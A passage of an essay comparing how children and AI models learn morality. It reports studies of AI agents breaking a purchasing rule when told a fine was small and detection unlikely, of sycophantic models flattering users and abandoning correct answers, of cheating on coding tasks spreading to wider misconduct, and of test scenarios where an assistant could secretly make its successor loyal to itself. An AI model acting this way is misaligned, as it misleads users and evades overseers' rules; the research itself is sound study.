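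Parece and colleagues studied adults, so we don't know at what age children come to see moral loopholes this way. The published loophole studies don't follow children to see whether those who use more loopholes later lie or cheat more, so there is no human finding to compare with MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that a model's cheating on coding tasks led to much wider misconduct.

### Does any measure invite gaming?

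Perhaps it doesn't matter that Avni and the boat reached similar results in different ways, if both are examples of a more general law. In 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. People soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents began to breed rats for the money. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that this story has the same structure as many others. A regulator (here the government) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards agents according to a proxy (the number of tails). Because the proxy is imperfect, rewarding it creates pressure that makes it a worse guide to the goal.

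John and colleagues find this pattern in schools that teach to the test, in AI systems and within a single brain, where a sweet taste can stand in for nutrition. Selection or reinforcement can produce it without anyone intending it or being aware of it, so the theory covers the boat as well as the rat breeders. However, the proxy diverges from the goal only if nothing in the system counteracts the pressure. Critics who replied to the article have disputed some of its biological examples, including runaway sexual selection, and have stressed that the resources needed to produce a proxy affect whether it fails.

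The theory is useful to anyone designing a sticker chart. Suppose a teacher gives a star for every kind act. During break, a boy has time either to help one classmate who has hurt his knee, which earns one star, or to lend pencils to two classmates who already have some, which earns two. If he cares only about stars, he will lend the pencils. If he also values really helping at *c* stars, helping the injured classmate is worth 1 + *c* to him and lending the pencils is worth 2, so he will help the injured classmate only if *c* is greater than 1.

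John and colleagues' theory explains what the stars do to a boy with a given value of *c*. It could also explain why a teacher who counts stars might overestimate how kind her class is. But moral learning is largely about how *c* changes, and the theory, which covers peacocks and rat tails as well as children, is too general to make a specific prediction about that. The stars might lower *c*, just as the promised certificates seem to have made drawing less attractive, or leave it unchanged. The boy who lends pencils might even discover that he likes being generous.

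It does, however, suggest looking for what counteracts the pressure. Parents counteract it partly by not relying on one fixed measure. A mother can see the toys on the bed and tell Avni, "You knew perfectly well what I meant." According to one reply to John and colleagues, institutions often adopt objective measures because they don't trust personal judgement to be fair. A teacher with thirty pupils may have good reason to do the same, but she then gives up some of the protection that a parent's judgement provides.

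### When does a penalty become a price?

Penalties can fail in a similar way. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had seen lateness as an imposition on the staff, and the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy.

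Another possible explanation is that the parents' values didn't change. Before the fine, they may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would turn their child away. They learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild. Removing the fine wouldn't make them forget this, so both explanations fit the lasting effect.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found a similar effect in AI agents. They had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of printer toner. They told the assistant to keep costs down, but also that the state required an environmental certificate for purchases of this size. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Given only these instructions, 10 of the models chose a certified supplier every time. When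 the researchers added that the company was unlikely to be caught and that the fine was $2,400, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the rule only 34 per cent of the time, and its Gemma 4 48 per cent.

Five models still obeyed every time. But when Okamoto and colleagues stated the rule more neutrally, saying only that a regulation covered such purchases, mentioning the weak fine reduced compliance in half the models. Kimi K2.5's compliance fell from 93 to 40 per cent.

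Okamoto and colleagues interpret this as the day-care effect, in which a penalty leads people to calculate whether breaking a rule is worthwhile instead of treating the rule as a duty. The fine was no larger than the saving, so an agent that weighed only money would break the rule unless it was certain to be caught. When the researchers described a fine of $7,200 and a likely audit, Gemini went back to obeying the strictly worded rule every time. But the agents given the weak fine also read that the company would probably not be caught. That could have lowered compliance without making the rule seem any less like a duty. Testing the fine and the chance of being caught separately would show which of them mattered.

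The day-care study has the same ambiguity, so psychologists could at least learn from the experiment on models which conditions to separate when studying people. If parents charge a child 50p for each rude word, for example, she may conclude that paying makes rudeness acceptable, or she may still think it wrong but be relieved that it costs so little. Requiring an apology as well might help with the first problem by reminding her that she had hurt someone, but it would do little about the second.

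## Is sycophancy in models like the wish to please in people?

A child who has to apologise for every rude word may learn that saying sorry pleases her mother, whether or not she means it. A model can learn something similar, because praising a panicking presenter's muddled slides may well get it a better rating than pointing out the muddle. If models and people both learn to agree with others because they are rewarded for it, research on sycophancy might show which ways of grading people make them insincere.

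### How does agreement earn a higher score?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that the assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", an early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

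Sharma and colleagues then examined 15,000 pairs of replies that human raters had compared. Other things being equal, raters tended to choose the reply that matched the user's beliefs. This was one of the best predictors of their choices, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

Raters might favour agreement because they enjoy it, or because they can't tell that it's wrong. In another test, crowd-workers chose between a helpful correction of somebody else's misconception and a persuasive reply that endorsed it. Neither reply flattered the crowd-workers, but they still chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. For the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the correction almost half the time. A pupil whose teacher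 doesn't know the subject could likewise learn to sound convincing without any wish to please.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that a model can either agree with a user's false claim or correct it, and that raters choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time. The resulting difference in the reward model's scores multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/β). If the model agreed 30 per cent of the time before this training, it will agree 39 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 68 per cent when β is 0.25. The effect depends on the model already being inclined to agree. If it agreed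 only once in a thousand times, training with β at 0.25 would raise that to about five in a thousand.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

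Sycophancy also affects personal advice, where there may be no fact to get wrong. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's desired self-image too much. When people asked for advice, models offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of their replies, and humans did so in 22 per cent. *FIGS* (2026) objects that such a measure counts warmth as sycophancy, so a cold reply can score better than a kind and honest one. That objection doesn't apply to *ELEPHANT*'s results on verdicts. When forum users had agreed that a person behaved badly, the models cleared that person 42 per cent of the time on average. But the human figures come from strangers on the internet, and a friend might have been more lenient.

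### Do models agree before anyone rewards them for it?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. When users described themselves and their opinions, the base models sided with them about 72 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. Fine-tuning on examples raised this to between 80 and 92 per cent. The next stage, training on raters' preferences, raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons across three tests, by about 4 points on average.

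This seriously undermines the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, raters' tastes may still have influenced the new models indirectly, because many of the fine-tuning examples were written by leading companies' models, which had already been trained on human preferences.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement by separating deference from the effect of merely mentioning an answer. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Even the base models moved towards the claim, and a professor's claim moved them more than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. But much of this movement wasn't deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing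 it had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

The other behaviour was giving up an answer when the user objected. When the user expressed doubt without offering a reason or alternative, base models mostly kept their correct answers, while all the later versions gave them up more often. This tendency could appear before preference training. In one family of models, the version fine-tuned on examples gave in most, and preference training then reduced this.

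### Two reasons to agree

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two kinds of social influence. Normative influence leads people to conform to what others expect, while informational influence leads them to accept what others say as evidence about reality. A girl who says she likes a band because her friends do is under normative influence. If she takes an umbrella because everyone else has one, the influence is informational.

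In one experiment, 101 students matched the lengths of lines after learning the answers of three other people, who were wrong in 24 of 36 trials. Students who sat with the others and answered aloud averaged 7.1 errors in the direction of the group. Those who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons averaged 5.9. In Solomon Asch's earlier version of the task, people who judged alone averaged fewer than one. Most of the influence seems to have remained when the others couldn't see who was answering, although some students hadn't realised that their answers were anonymous.

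Deutsch and Gerard also told some of the students behind partitions that they belonged to a group, and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Their average number of errors nevertheless rose to 12.5. Seven of these 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others.

The base models' response to a professor looks like informational influence. Giving in to an objection that gives no reasons looks more like normative influence, and Yao and colleagues call it compliance when a model abandons answers it is sure of as readily as ones it is unsure of. But Deutsch and Gerard expected uncertainty to make people more open to both kinds, and their students did conform more when they judged the lines from memory. So a model that gives in equally whether or not it is sure doesn't closely resemble a person under either kind of influence.

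Another difference is that committing to an answer made people more resistant but apparently did little to protect models. Students who first wrote their answer on a sheet that the experimenter would collect made only 2.5 errors face to face. Yao and colleagues' later models adopted a user's wrong answer on 12 to 52 per cent of questions when the user suggested it before they answered, but on 61 to 100 per cent when the user suggested it afterwards. The comparison is imperfect, because a user who suggests a different answer after the model has answered is contradicting it, whereas the students' companions were only giving their own judgements.

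### When do children start to please people?

In 2007, Genyue Fu and Kang Lee asked children aged three to six to rate drawings with the artist either present or absent. According to University of Toronto Magazine's *When Flattery Rears Its Head*, the three-year-olds didn't flatter the artist, about half of the four-year-olds did, and flattery was common at five and six. *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé, 2012) reports that six-year-olds in a follow-up raised their ratings more for people they were likely to meet again.

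Chevallier and colleagues used the same task with 36 teenage boys, half of them autistic. Each boy rated some drawings, and then a second experimenter claimed to have made one of them and asked him to rate it again. The boys without autism raised their ratings by about one point on a seven-point scale, while the autistic boys showed no consistent change. Boys who said they enjoyed other people's company more also tended to flatter more. That fits a wish to please, though the groups could also have differed because the boys without autism better understood the artist's feelings.

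Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, tested whether four-year-olds believe what they say when they agree with their peers. Four children looked at what they thought were identical picture books and identified an animal as the daddy, mummy or baby by its size. One child's book sometimes showed a different animal, so she heard three classmates give what looked to her like a wrong answer. The 18 children in this position went along with the others on 31.5 per cent of these occasions when they had to answer aloud, but on only 9.3 per cent when they pointed silently and only the experimenter saw.

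Even the private figure may overstate how often the children were persuaded. When pointing, they chose the other wrong animal, which nobody had suggested, 4.6 per cent of the time, so perhaps half of their private agreement was ordinary error. They evidently did not believe most of the wrong answers they agreed with in public.

Pleasing people can also be kind. In *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict*, Sun, Du and Cui (2026) had Chinese children aged 4 to 11 judge a bad painting. When the artist was present and sad, 75 per cent called it good, compared with 17 per cent when the artist was absent and didn't care. The artist's sadness made a difference even when the artist was absent and the child had little to gain by flattery. Older children told more of these white lies.

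In a second study, the painting was for a competition, and some children heard that honest criticism would let the artist improve it. Here the trend with age reversed. About 31 per cent of six- and seven-year-olds called the painting good, compared with 14 per cent of ten- and eleven-year-olds. The older children seem to have considered what would help the artist as well as what would please her.

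### Does a model privately disagree?

Haun and Tomasello could show that a child knew better because she pointed to the right animal moments later. Similarly, a model that repeats a user's mistake can often give the right answer when asked separately. Sharma and colleagues used only poems that the assistants could attribute to the right poet, then named the wrong poet when asking for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the mistake without correcting it.

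This shows that the model can produce the right answer, but not that it still holds that answer while it agrees with the user. Asking again in a new conversation wouldn't settle this, because the user's claim would no longer be in the model's context, whereas the child who points has just heard her classmates. Yao and colleagues cite a study of models' internal activity, which found that the more authoritative the source of a wrong claim, the harder it was to read the correct answer from that activity. In those cases, the claim seems to have changed more than the model's stated answer. Hidden disagreement of the kind Haun and Tomasello found in children may exist in other cases, such as when a user merely objects, but these experiments don't establish it.

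### Does it matter who will see the answer?

Models adjust to the person they are talking to. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested gave kinder feedback on a poem when the user claimed to have written it, much as a five-year-old is kinder about a drawing when the artist is there. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, a user who insisted on an answer swayed the models more than a professor who simply stated one. The same was true of base models, which nobody had trained to win approval, so what looks like a response to social pressure may not be one.

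These experiments vary who made a claim or wrote a poem, but not who will see the reply. In a closer equivalent of the picture-book study, a user would give a model a wrong answer and then ask for the model's own. Researchers would tell the model in half of the conversations that the user will read its answer, and in the other half that the answer will go to a private record. If the model agreed much more often when the user would read its answer, its agreement would resemble the four-year-olds'. If it agreed equally often in both conditions, informational influence or habit would be a better explanation.

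### Does empty praise stop working?

People who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason not to flatter too freely. If an artist's drawings are equally likely to be good or bad, and a friend praises all the good ones and a fifth of the bad ones, the odds that a drawing she praises is good are 5 to 1. If she praises everything, the odds stay even, and the artist should eventually notice.

How much this restrains people is unclear. In Fu and Lee's study, six-year-olds flattered people more when they expected to see them again. Chevallier and colleagues cite a review of 69 studies in which flattery tended to make flatterers more likeable and was associated with advantages such as tips and pay rises. In *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), adults enjoyed flattery less than sincere praise but more than the neutral comparison, even though they rated it as flattery. People may discount empty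 praise without punishing the person who gives it.

The usual training of models barely allows for such punishment, because raters judge a reply without living with the advice. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of the model changes over time. Withdrawing the update did penalise the flattery, but the company made that decision after the training was over. Longer experience might not have taught the model to be honest anyway. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research showing that users can prefer sycophantic advice about their relationships and trust it more.

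Repeated pressure seems to affect children and models differently. In Haun and Tomasello's study, children conformed less as the public trials went on, perhaps because nothing bad happened when they disagreed. Studies that Yao and colleagues cite found that models abandoned more of their answers as users kept objecting. But the children's classmates never argued with them, so a fair comparison would need classmates who keep telling the children they are wrong.

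### Do people learn to agree with those who grade them?

The most useful idea from this research is that a learner graded mainly by the people it serves will learn to agree with them. This idea doesn't require people and models to share a mechanism. It is a special case of the wider claim that rewarding a measure makes it a worse guide to its goal, and people knew that courtiers flatter kings long before language models existed. Research on models adds a clearer idea of when the effect should be large.

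In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, grades teach flattery only if agreement earns better grades than correction and the learner already agrees some of the time. OpenAI's account suggests that a second standard that doesn't depend on pleasing the user can limit this effect. Raters' preference for agreement also varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* finds that the replies people prefer are only somewhat more validating on average, and that the preference is often strongest where agreement is right. So grades from the people being served won't always teach flattery, and may teach the opposite if those people value correction.

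The results from Yang and colleagues also show how a study of people could go wrong. Suppose teachers with high ratings from their students mark more generously. Ratings may have made them generous, but they may have been generous before anyone rated them, or stricter teachers may have left. Yang and colleagues could separate such possibilities by testing the same model after each stage. An equivalent study of people would follow the same teachers from before their ratings count towards their pay until well afterwards.

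A university could randomly choose which departments start using ratings in this way first. Outside examiners would re-mark a sample of essays without seeing the teacher's mark, and researchers would track the students' results in their next course, taught by somebody else. If teachers' marks rose while the outside marks and later results stayed the same, teachers would have learned from the ratings to please students. If the students also did better later, teachers might have learned to teach better.

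Researchers could test what people privately think by studying workers whose pay depends on customers' ratings. A garage could introduce such pay at some branches before others. Researchers posing as customers would bring in cars with worn brakes and remark that the brakes seem fine. A mechanic who agrees with the customer but records the wear in the workshop's log still knows the brakes are worn, like the children who pointed to the right animal. A mechanic who stops looking for wear has changed in a way that matters more to the next driver, whose worn brakes may also go unnoticed.

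Neither study would show whether grading changes a child's values. To test that, ten-year-olds could give younger children advice on their drawings over several weeks. Half would earn stickers according to how much the younger children liked the advice, and half according to how much the drawings improved. Afterwards, all of them would advise a new child without earning stickers. If those graded on being liked still gave emptier praise than the others, the grading would have left a habit. If they also privately rated bad drawings more highly, it would have changed their judgement too.

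## Are models independent evidence, or do they repeat what people have written about character?

A researcher can retrain a model in days, while studies of mechanics and ten-year-olds would take months, so using models in place of people would save time. But a language model learned by predicting what people wrote, and people have written a great deal about how one vice goes with another. Cruella de Vil, who wants a coat made from puppy fur, is also rude to her staff and drives dangerously. In William Hogarth's prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), Tom Nero torments a dog as a boy, beats a horse as a young man and later murders his lover.

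When a model that has learned to cheat starts behaving badly in other ways, it may only be imitating the cheats in stories like these. Its behaviour would then be evidence of what writers believe about bad people, not of any law of moral learning. Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. A parent who took the model's behaviour as confirmation of her fears about small lies would be making the same mistake, because the model would only be repeating what people already believe.

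Such confirmation is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one kind of dishonesty leads to others in children. If it does, there is a 90 per cent chance that literature will be full of thoroughly bad villains. If it doesn't, the chance is still 80 per cent, because such villains are easy to write and useful as warnings. Confirmation from a model that faithfully picks up whatever literature contains should then raise her estimate from 50 to about 53 per cent. If she already knew what the stories were like, it shouldn't change her estimate at all.

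### How strongly do people believe that traits go together?

Psychologists call a person's assumptions about which traits go together an implicit personality theory. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Solomon Asch read two groups of students a list of seven traits that supposedly described someone. The groups heard identical lists, except that one included "warm" and the other "cold". About 91 per cent of the students who heard "warm" thought the person was generous, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard "cold". But nearly everyone in both groups thought he was honest, so the students took warmth as a sign of generosity but not of honesty.

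A general impression can also change how people see particular details, which psychologists call the halo effect. For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson filmed two interviews with a lecturer who had a Belgian accent. He was friendly in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the friendly interview tended to find his accent, looks and mannerisms appealing, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating.

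People treat wrongdoing as a clue to character too. In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (2015), Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and Daniel Diermeier argue that we judge acts partly by what they reveal about the person. They discuss a study about two men who learn that their girlfriends have been unfaithful. One beats up his girlfriend and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. Participants thought that attacking the woman was the worse act, but that the man who attacked the cat had the worse character.

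Betley and colleagues' results fit this way of judging people surprisingly well. Hiding a security flaw in a stranger's code may do little harm, but it's hard to think of a decent reason to do it. Supplying the same code for a class, however, reveals nothing bad about the person. Most human readers would draw the same distinction as the model.

Both the objection and sound reasoning about character would predict this match, so it doesn't show that the model has copied a human mistake. To show that, we need cases in which people's beliefs about character are wrong.

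### Is the belief stronger than the facts?

In the 1920s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb had the staff of a boys' summer camp keep daily records of outgoing behaviour, such as how much each boy talked at meals. Behaviours that were supposed to reflect the same trait had an average correlation of only about 0.14 in the daily records, but about 0.49 when the staff rated the boys from memory. The staff seem to have filled the gaps in their memories with their ideas of what an outgoing boy is like.

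Chance variation in the daily records would have hidden some of the real consistency. But even if half of the variation in every record were due to chance, correcting for it would raise 0.14 only to 0.28.

People also overestimate the consistency of honesty. Hartshorne and May found a correlation of 0.23 between different tests of honesty. This means roughly that if Jane was more honest than Jill on one test, she has a 57 per cent chance of being more honest on another. In *The Psychometrics of Everyday Life* (1986), Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett asked people questions of this kind, and the answers implied a far higher correlation.

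If the people who wrote a model's training text shared this belief, the model has probably learned it too. It could then predict very well what we would expect Jill to do after one lie, but be quite wrong about what she would actually do.

### What if the stories are roughly right?

Writers have spent their lives watching other people, and different kinds of misconduct tend to occur in the same people. Literature might have fewer thorough villains if real vices were unrelated. If the chance of finding so many in literature were 90 per cent when dishonesty spreads and 30 per cent when it doesn't, the parent in the earlier example should go from 50 to 75 per cent confident that it spreads.

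But she would be relying on the stories, using the model as a convenient summary of more of them than anyone could read. Most villains are already bad when their stories begin, so a story can be right that cheats are often cruel without showing that cheating made them cruel. Tom Nero does change, but Hogarth made the prints to discourage cruelty to animals, so he had a reason to make cruelty to a dog seem more likely to lead to murder than it is.

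A better reply is that children also learn from stories. Kang Lee and colleagues tested this in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014). Children aged three to seven had a chance to peek at a toy after an adult told them not to. They heard a story before the adult asked whether they had peeked. Those who heard about the young George Washington admitting he had cut down a cherry tree were more likely to confess than those who heard an unrelated story. *Pinocchio* and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which liars suffer for their lies, made no clear difference.

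Children also learn from what other people expect of them. In Grusec and Redler's study, eight-year-olds who were told that they were the kind of people who like to help later helped with quite different tasks. Something similar may happen with bad conduct. In 2010, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 experiments that assigned young offenders either to formal processing by the justice system or to something milder. Formal processing didn't reduce later offending and seemed to increase it slightly. Being officially treated as a delinquent may be part of the reason, but a court case also changes much else in a teenager's life.

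So people may learn morality partly in a similar way, by taking on a character that others have described. If they do, the parent's worry is slightly misplaced. The fib about the toothbrush might do her daughter less harm than hearing that she is a liar, because the girl already has ideas, many from stories, about what liars are like. Results from the model can't show that this happens in children, but they make what parents say after a lie seem at least as important as the lie.

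### Would bad behaviour spread without the stories?

Some of the spread may not depend on what people have written. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language that made no reference to people. Every prompt was a string of symbols representing a sequence of steps, and every task had two acceptable kinds of answer. In one task, for example, the model could give either the last step or the first. The researchers taught it to give one kind throughout, then retrained it to give the other kind on a single task in a single "domain", the equivalent of a subject such as medicine.

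The model also began to give the new kind of answer in other domains. On the easiest task, such answers rose there by 15 to 18 percentage points, almost regardless of how many the model had seen in pretraining. On the hardest task, they rose by about 7 points when they made up about a third of the pretraining examples, and by 15 when they made up all of them. What a model has read can therefore increase the spread to other domains, but some of that spread occurs even when the model has no villains to imitate.

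But the switch spread much less to different tasks, and Askin and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language. Models that had learned to give bad medical advice gave bad financial advice more readily than they wrote bad summaries. Li and colleagues also found that questions closer to the training examples drew more harmful answers. This sort of learning can explain how training on bad advice about cars leads to bad advice about money, but it explains less well how training on insecure code leads a model to suggest hiring a hitman. The artificial language can't help explain that, because neither of its two kinds of answer was right or wrong.

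Animals and people generalise in this modest way too. Pavlov's dogs, trained to expect food after one tone, also salivated at similar tones. A girl who has learned that falsely saying "yes, I've done it" ends questions about brushing her teeth may say it again when her father asks about washing her hands. She can do that without any idea of what liars are like. This kind of generalisation is probably the part of the model results that depends least on human writing, but it only gives reason to worry about similar fibs.

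### What happens when researchers change what a model reads?

The most direct way to test the objection is to change the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for writing about AI. They pretrained four versions of a fairly small model, told each that it was an AI assistant, and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them bad but tempting. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals.

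| Pretraining text | Bad choices on situations the added documents covered | Bad choices on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the text. What people write about AI therefore affects how a model behaves in the role of an AI, which strongly supports the objection. But the effect of the bad examples was small and didn't extend to new situations. The model given those examples chose badly about as often as it would have by picking between the two options at random, so it had no overall preference for good or bad conduct. After all four models had the same further training as assistants, the one with the extra bad examples even behaved better than the ordinary one.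 Perhaps a model trained on more text about bad conduct can more easily learn what to avoid.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding rewritten classics, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories reduced bad choices much less than documents that described what an AI did in a high-stakes situation and why. But the documents also resembled the test questions more closely, so we can't conclude that stories in general have little effect. The story that worked in Lee and colleagues' study was also close to the test, since it was about owning up and the children heard it just before an adult asked whether they had peeked.

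The improved pretraining text did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained their models on narrow bad behaviour. Stories may still matter, because the filter removed discussion of AI and sinister non-human minds, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but wasn't aimed at human villains. Stories about characters such as Cruella de Vil would have stayed in the pretraining text.

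Vetter and colleagues tested whether training on text about villains is enough to make a model behave badly. They had already found web documents that strongly activate the features behind emergent misalignment. They cleaned up these documents, paired each with a suitable question, and fine-tuned three models to give the documents as answers. Many of the models' replies became incoherent, but fewer than 5 per cent were both coherent and harmful. They then had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, up to about 10 per cent of replies were harmful, and most of the rest were coherent. Answers inspired by random documents had a weaker effect.

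One suggestion is that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the role of assistant. That would explain why training on a villain's words has little effect until they sound like an assistant's reply, though the machine-written phrasing might also matter. Children can also read about many villains without becoming like them. On this account, the objection is right that the character comes from what people have written, but the model takes it on only through later training.

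A sharper experiment would vary which traits go with theft in the training text. Researchers could pretrain three small models, each on a large set of simple stories. Thieves would be as kind and truthful as everyone else in the first set, cruel liars in the second, and unusually kind in the third. The researchers would then train all three models to steal. If only the second model became cruel, the spread from theft to cruelty would come from the stories. If the third became kinder, that would be even better evidence, since a general tendency for bad behaviour to spread couldn't explain it. If all three became equally cruel, that would be strong evidence against the objection that models repeat what people have written about character.

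### Do models have people's moral categories?

The same question arises about how models represent morality. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, holds that people have several distinct moral concerns. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. Later versions add liberty to the concerns that protect individuals. The theory predicts that concerns of the same kind will be more closely related to each other than to concerns of the other kind.

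Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for these concerns in 14 models. For each concern, they compared a model's internal activity on short stories about violations, such as betraying a team, with its activity on other stories. They then checked whether they could use the difference to identify Reddit posts that people had labelled as about that concern. They could to some extent for all five concerns, even in models that had only been pretrained. Later training strengthened some of the distinctions and weakened others, but the models had already learned them by predicting text.

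The predicted grouping did not appear. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was mostly separate from the concerns it was expected to group with.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied three models from one family and also found no sign of the predicted division. The test had very little statistical power. There are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, so even if the predicted division had fitted best, the result would have had a one in ten chance of arising by luck, and the usual standard is one in twenty. Still, in the smallest model the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth out of ten.

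The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement reflects the statistics of the training text, such as which moral ideas people write about in similar ways. That is plausible, since the models had little else to learn from, but the study didn't measure those statistics directly. Yu and colleagues found that care and sanctity each stood apart from the other concerns, so the two studies disagree about the arrangement.

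Neither result counts much against the theory as an account of people. Yu and colleagues point out that the grouping isn't stable across human cultures either. If the models had reproduced it, sceptics could fairly have objected that the training text includes both people's moral arguments and many descriptions of the theory.

Yu and colleagues go too far when they claim that their results support theories that include several moral concerns over those that reduce morality to harm. English has different words for betrayal and cruelty, and a model has to distinguish them to predict what comes next, even if people condemn both acts because they are harmful. Elsewhere, the researchers accept that their results don't show how moral domains originate in human minds.

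### Evidence about a belief

Because of this objection, models may be better evidence about how people think character works than about how it forms. Those beliefs still matter because they affect how people act. A father who thinks his son's fib about brushing his teeth shows that the boy is dishonest will respond differently from one who thinks the boy dislikes toothpaste.

Models could also help researchers study what people in the past believed about character. Researchers could train one model only on eighteenth-century writing and another only on recent writing, then train both to be dishonest in the same small way. If the first also began to write like an idle drunk while the second became manipulative, historians would have a hypothesis about how ideas of bad character have changed, to check against letters and sermons.

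Researchers could test whether models only repeat people's beliefs about character. They could ask parents how likely a seven-year-old who lies about brushing her teeth is to cheat at games, take a classmate's pencil or hurt an animal. They could then train a model on similar small lies and measure how much each of the other kinds of misconduct increased. Finally, they could observe children often enough to average out chance variation. If the model's misconduct matched the parents' guesses better than the children's behaviour, it would have learned a belief about character. If it matched the children's behaviour even where the parents were wrong, it would have learned something about children that the parents' beliefs left out.

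## Which differences between the two learners block the comparison?

Even if a model's misconduct matched children's behaviour better than their parents' guesses did, the model would have learned in a way that no child has. It has no body, mother or classmates, and before anyone corrected its behaviour, it had read more than any person could. Sceptics sometimes treat these differences as enough to rule out the comparison, but its defenders can reply that a difference matters only if it changes the result in question. For example, having a tail doesn't make a mouse unsuitable for testing a liver drug, but having a different liver from ours might.

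The reply is sound, but for each result the defenders want to apply to children, they too have to consider which differences could change it.

### Words heard and words read

DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. According to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 40 million by the age of three. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, V4's training data contained about 600,000 times as many words as a three-year-old at the top of that range has heard.

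Children also learn more from each word they hear as they get older. Frank analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 young children could say. In his model, the odds that a child can say a given word rise in proportion to her age raised to a power, κ. If everything she heard counted equally at every age, κ would be 1. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

If a child has a 25 per cent chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months, her chance at 22 months would be 27 per cent with κ at 1 and 49 per cent with κ at 11. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" in one trip to the zoo. The small language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children showed no such acceleration.

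Frank studied vocabulary, and nobody has made the same measurement for moral rules. But if moral learning speeds up in anything like the same way, we can't use the number of examples a model needs to estimate the number a child needs. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples of insecure code, and we can't convert that into an equivalent number of a child's fibs about toothbrushes. A seven-year-old might draw a broad lesson from one successful lie, or she might already know so much about honesty that fifty would make little difference. This objection doesn't rule out the possibility that narrow training has broad effects.

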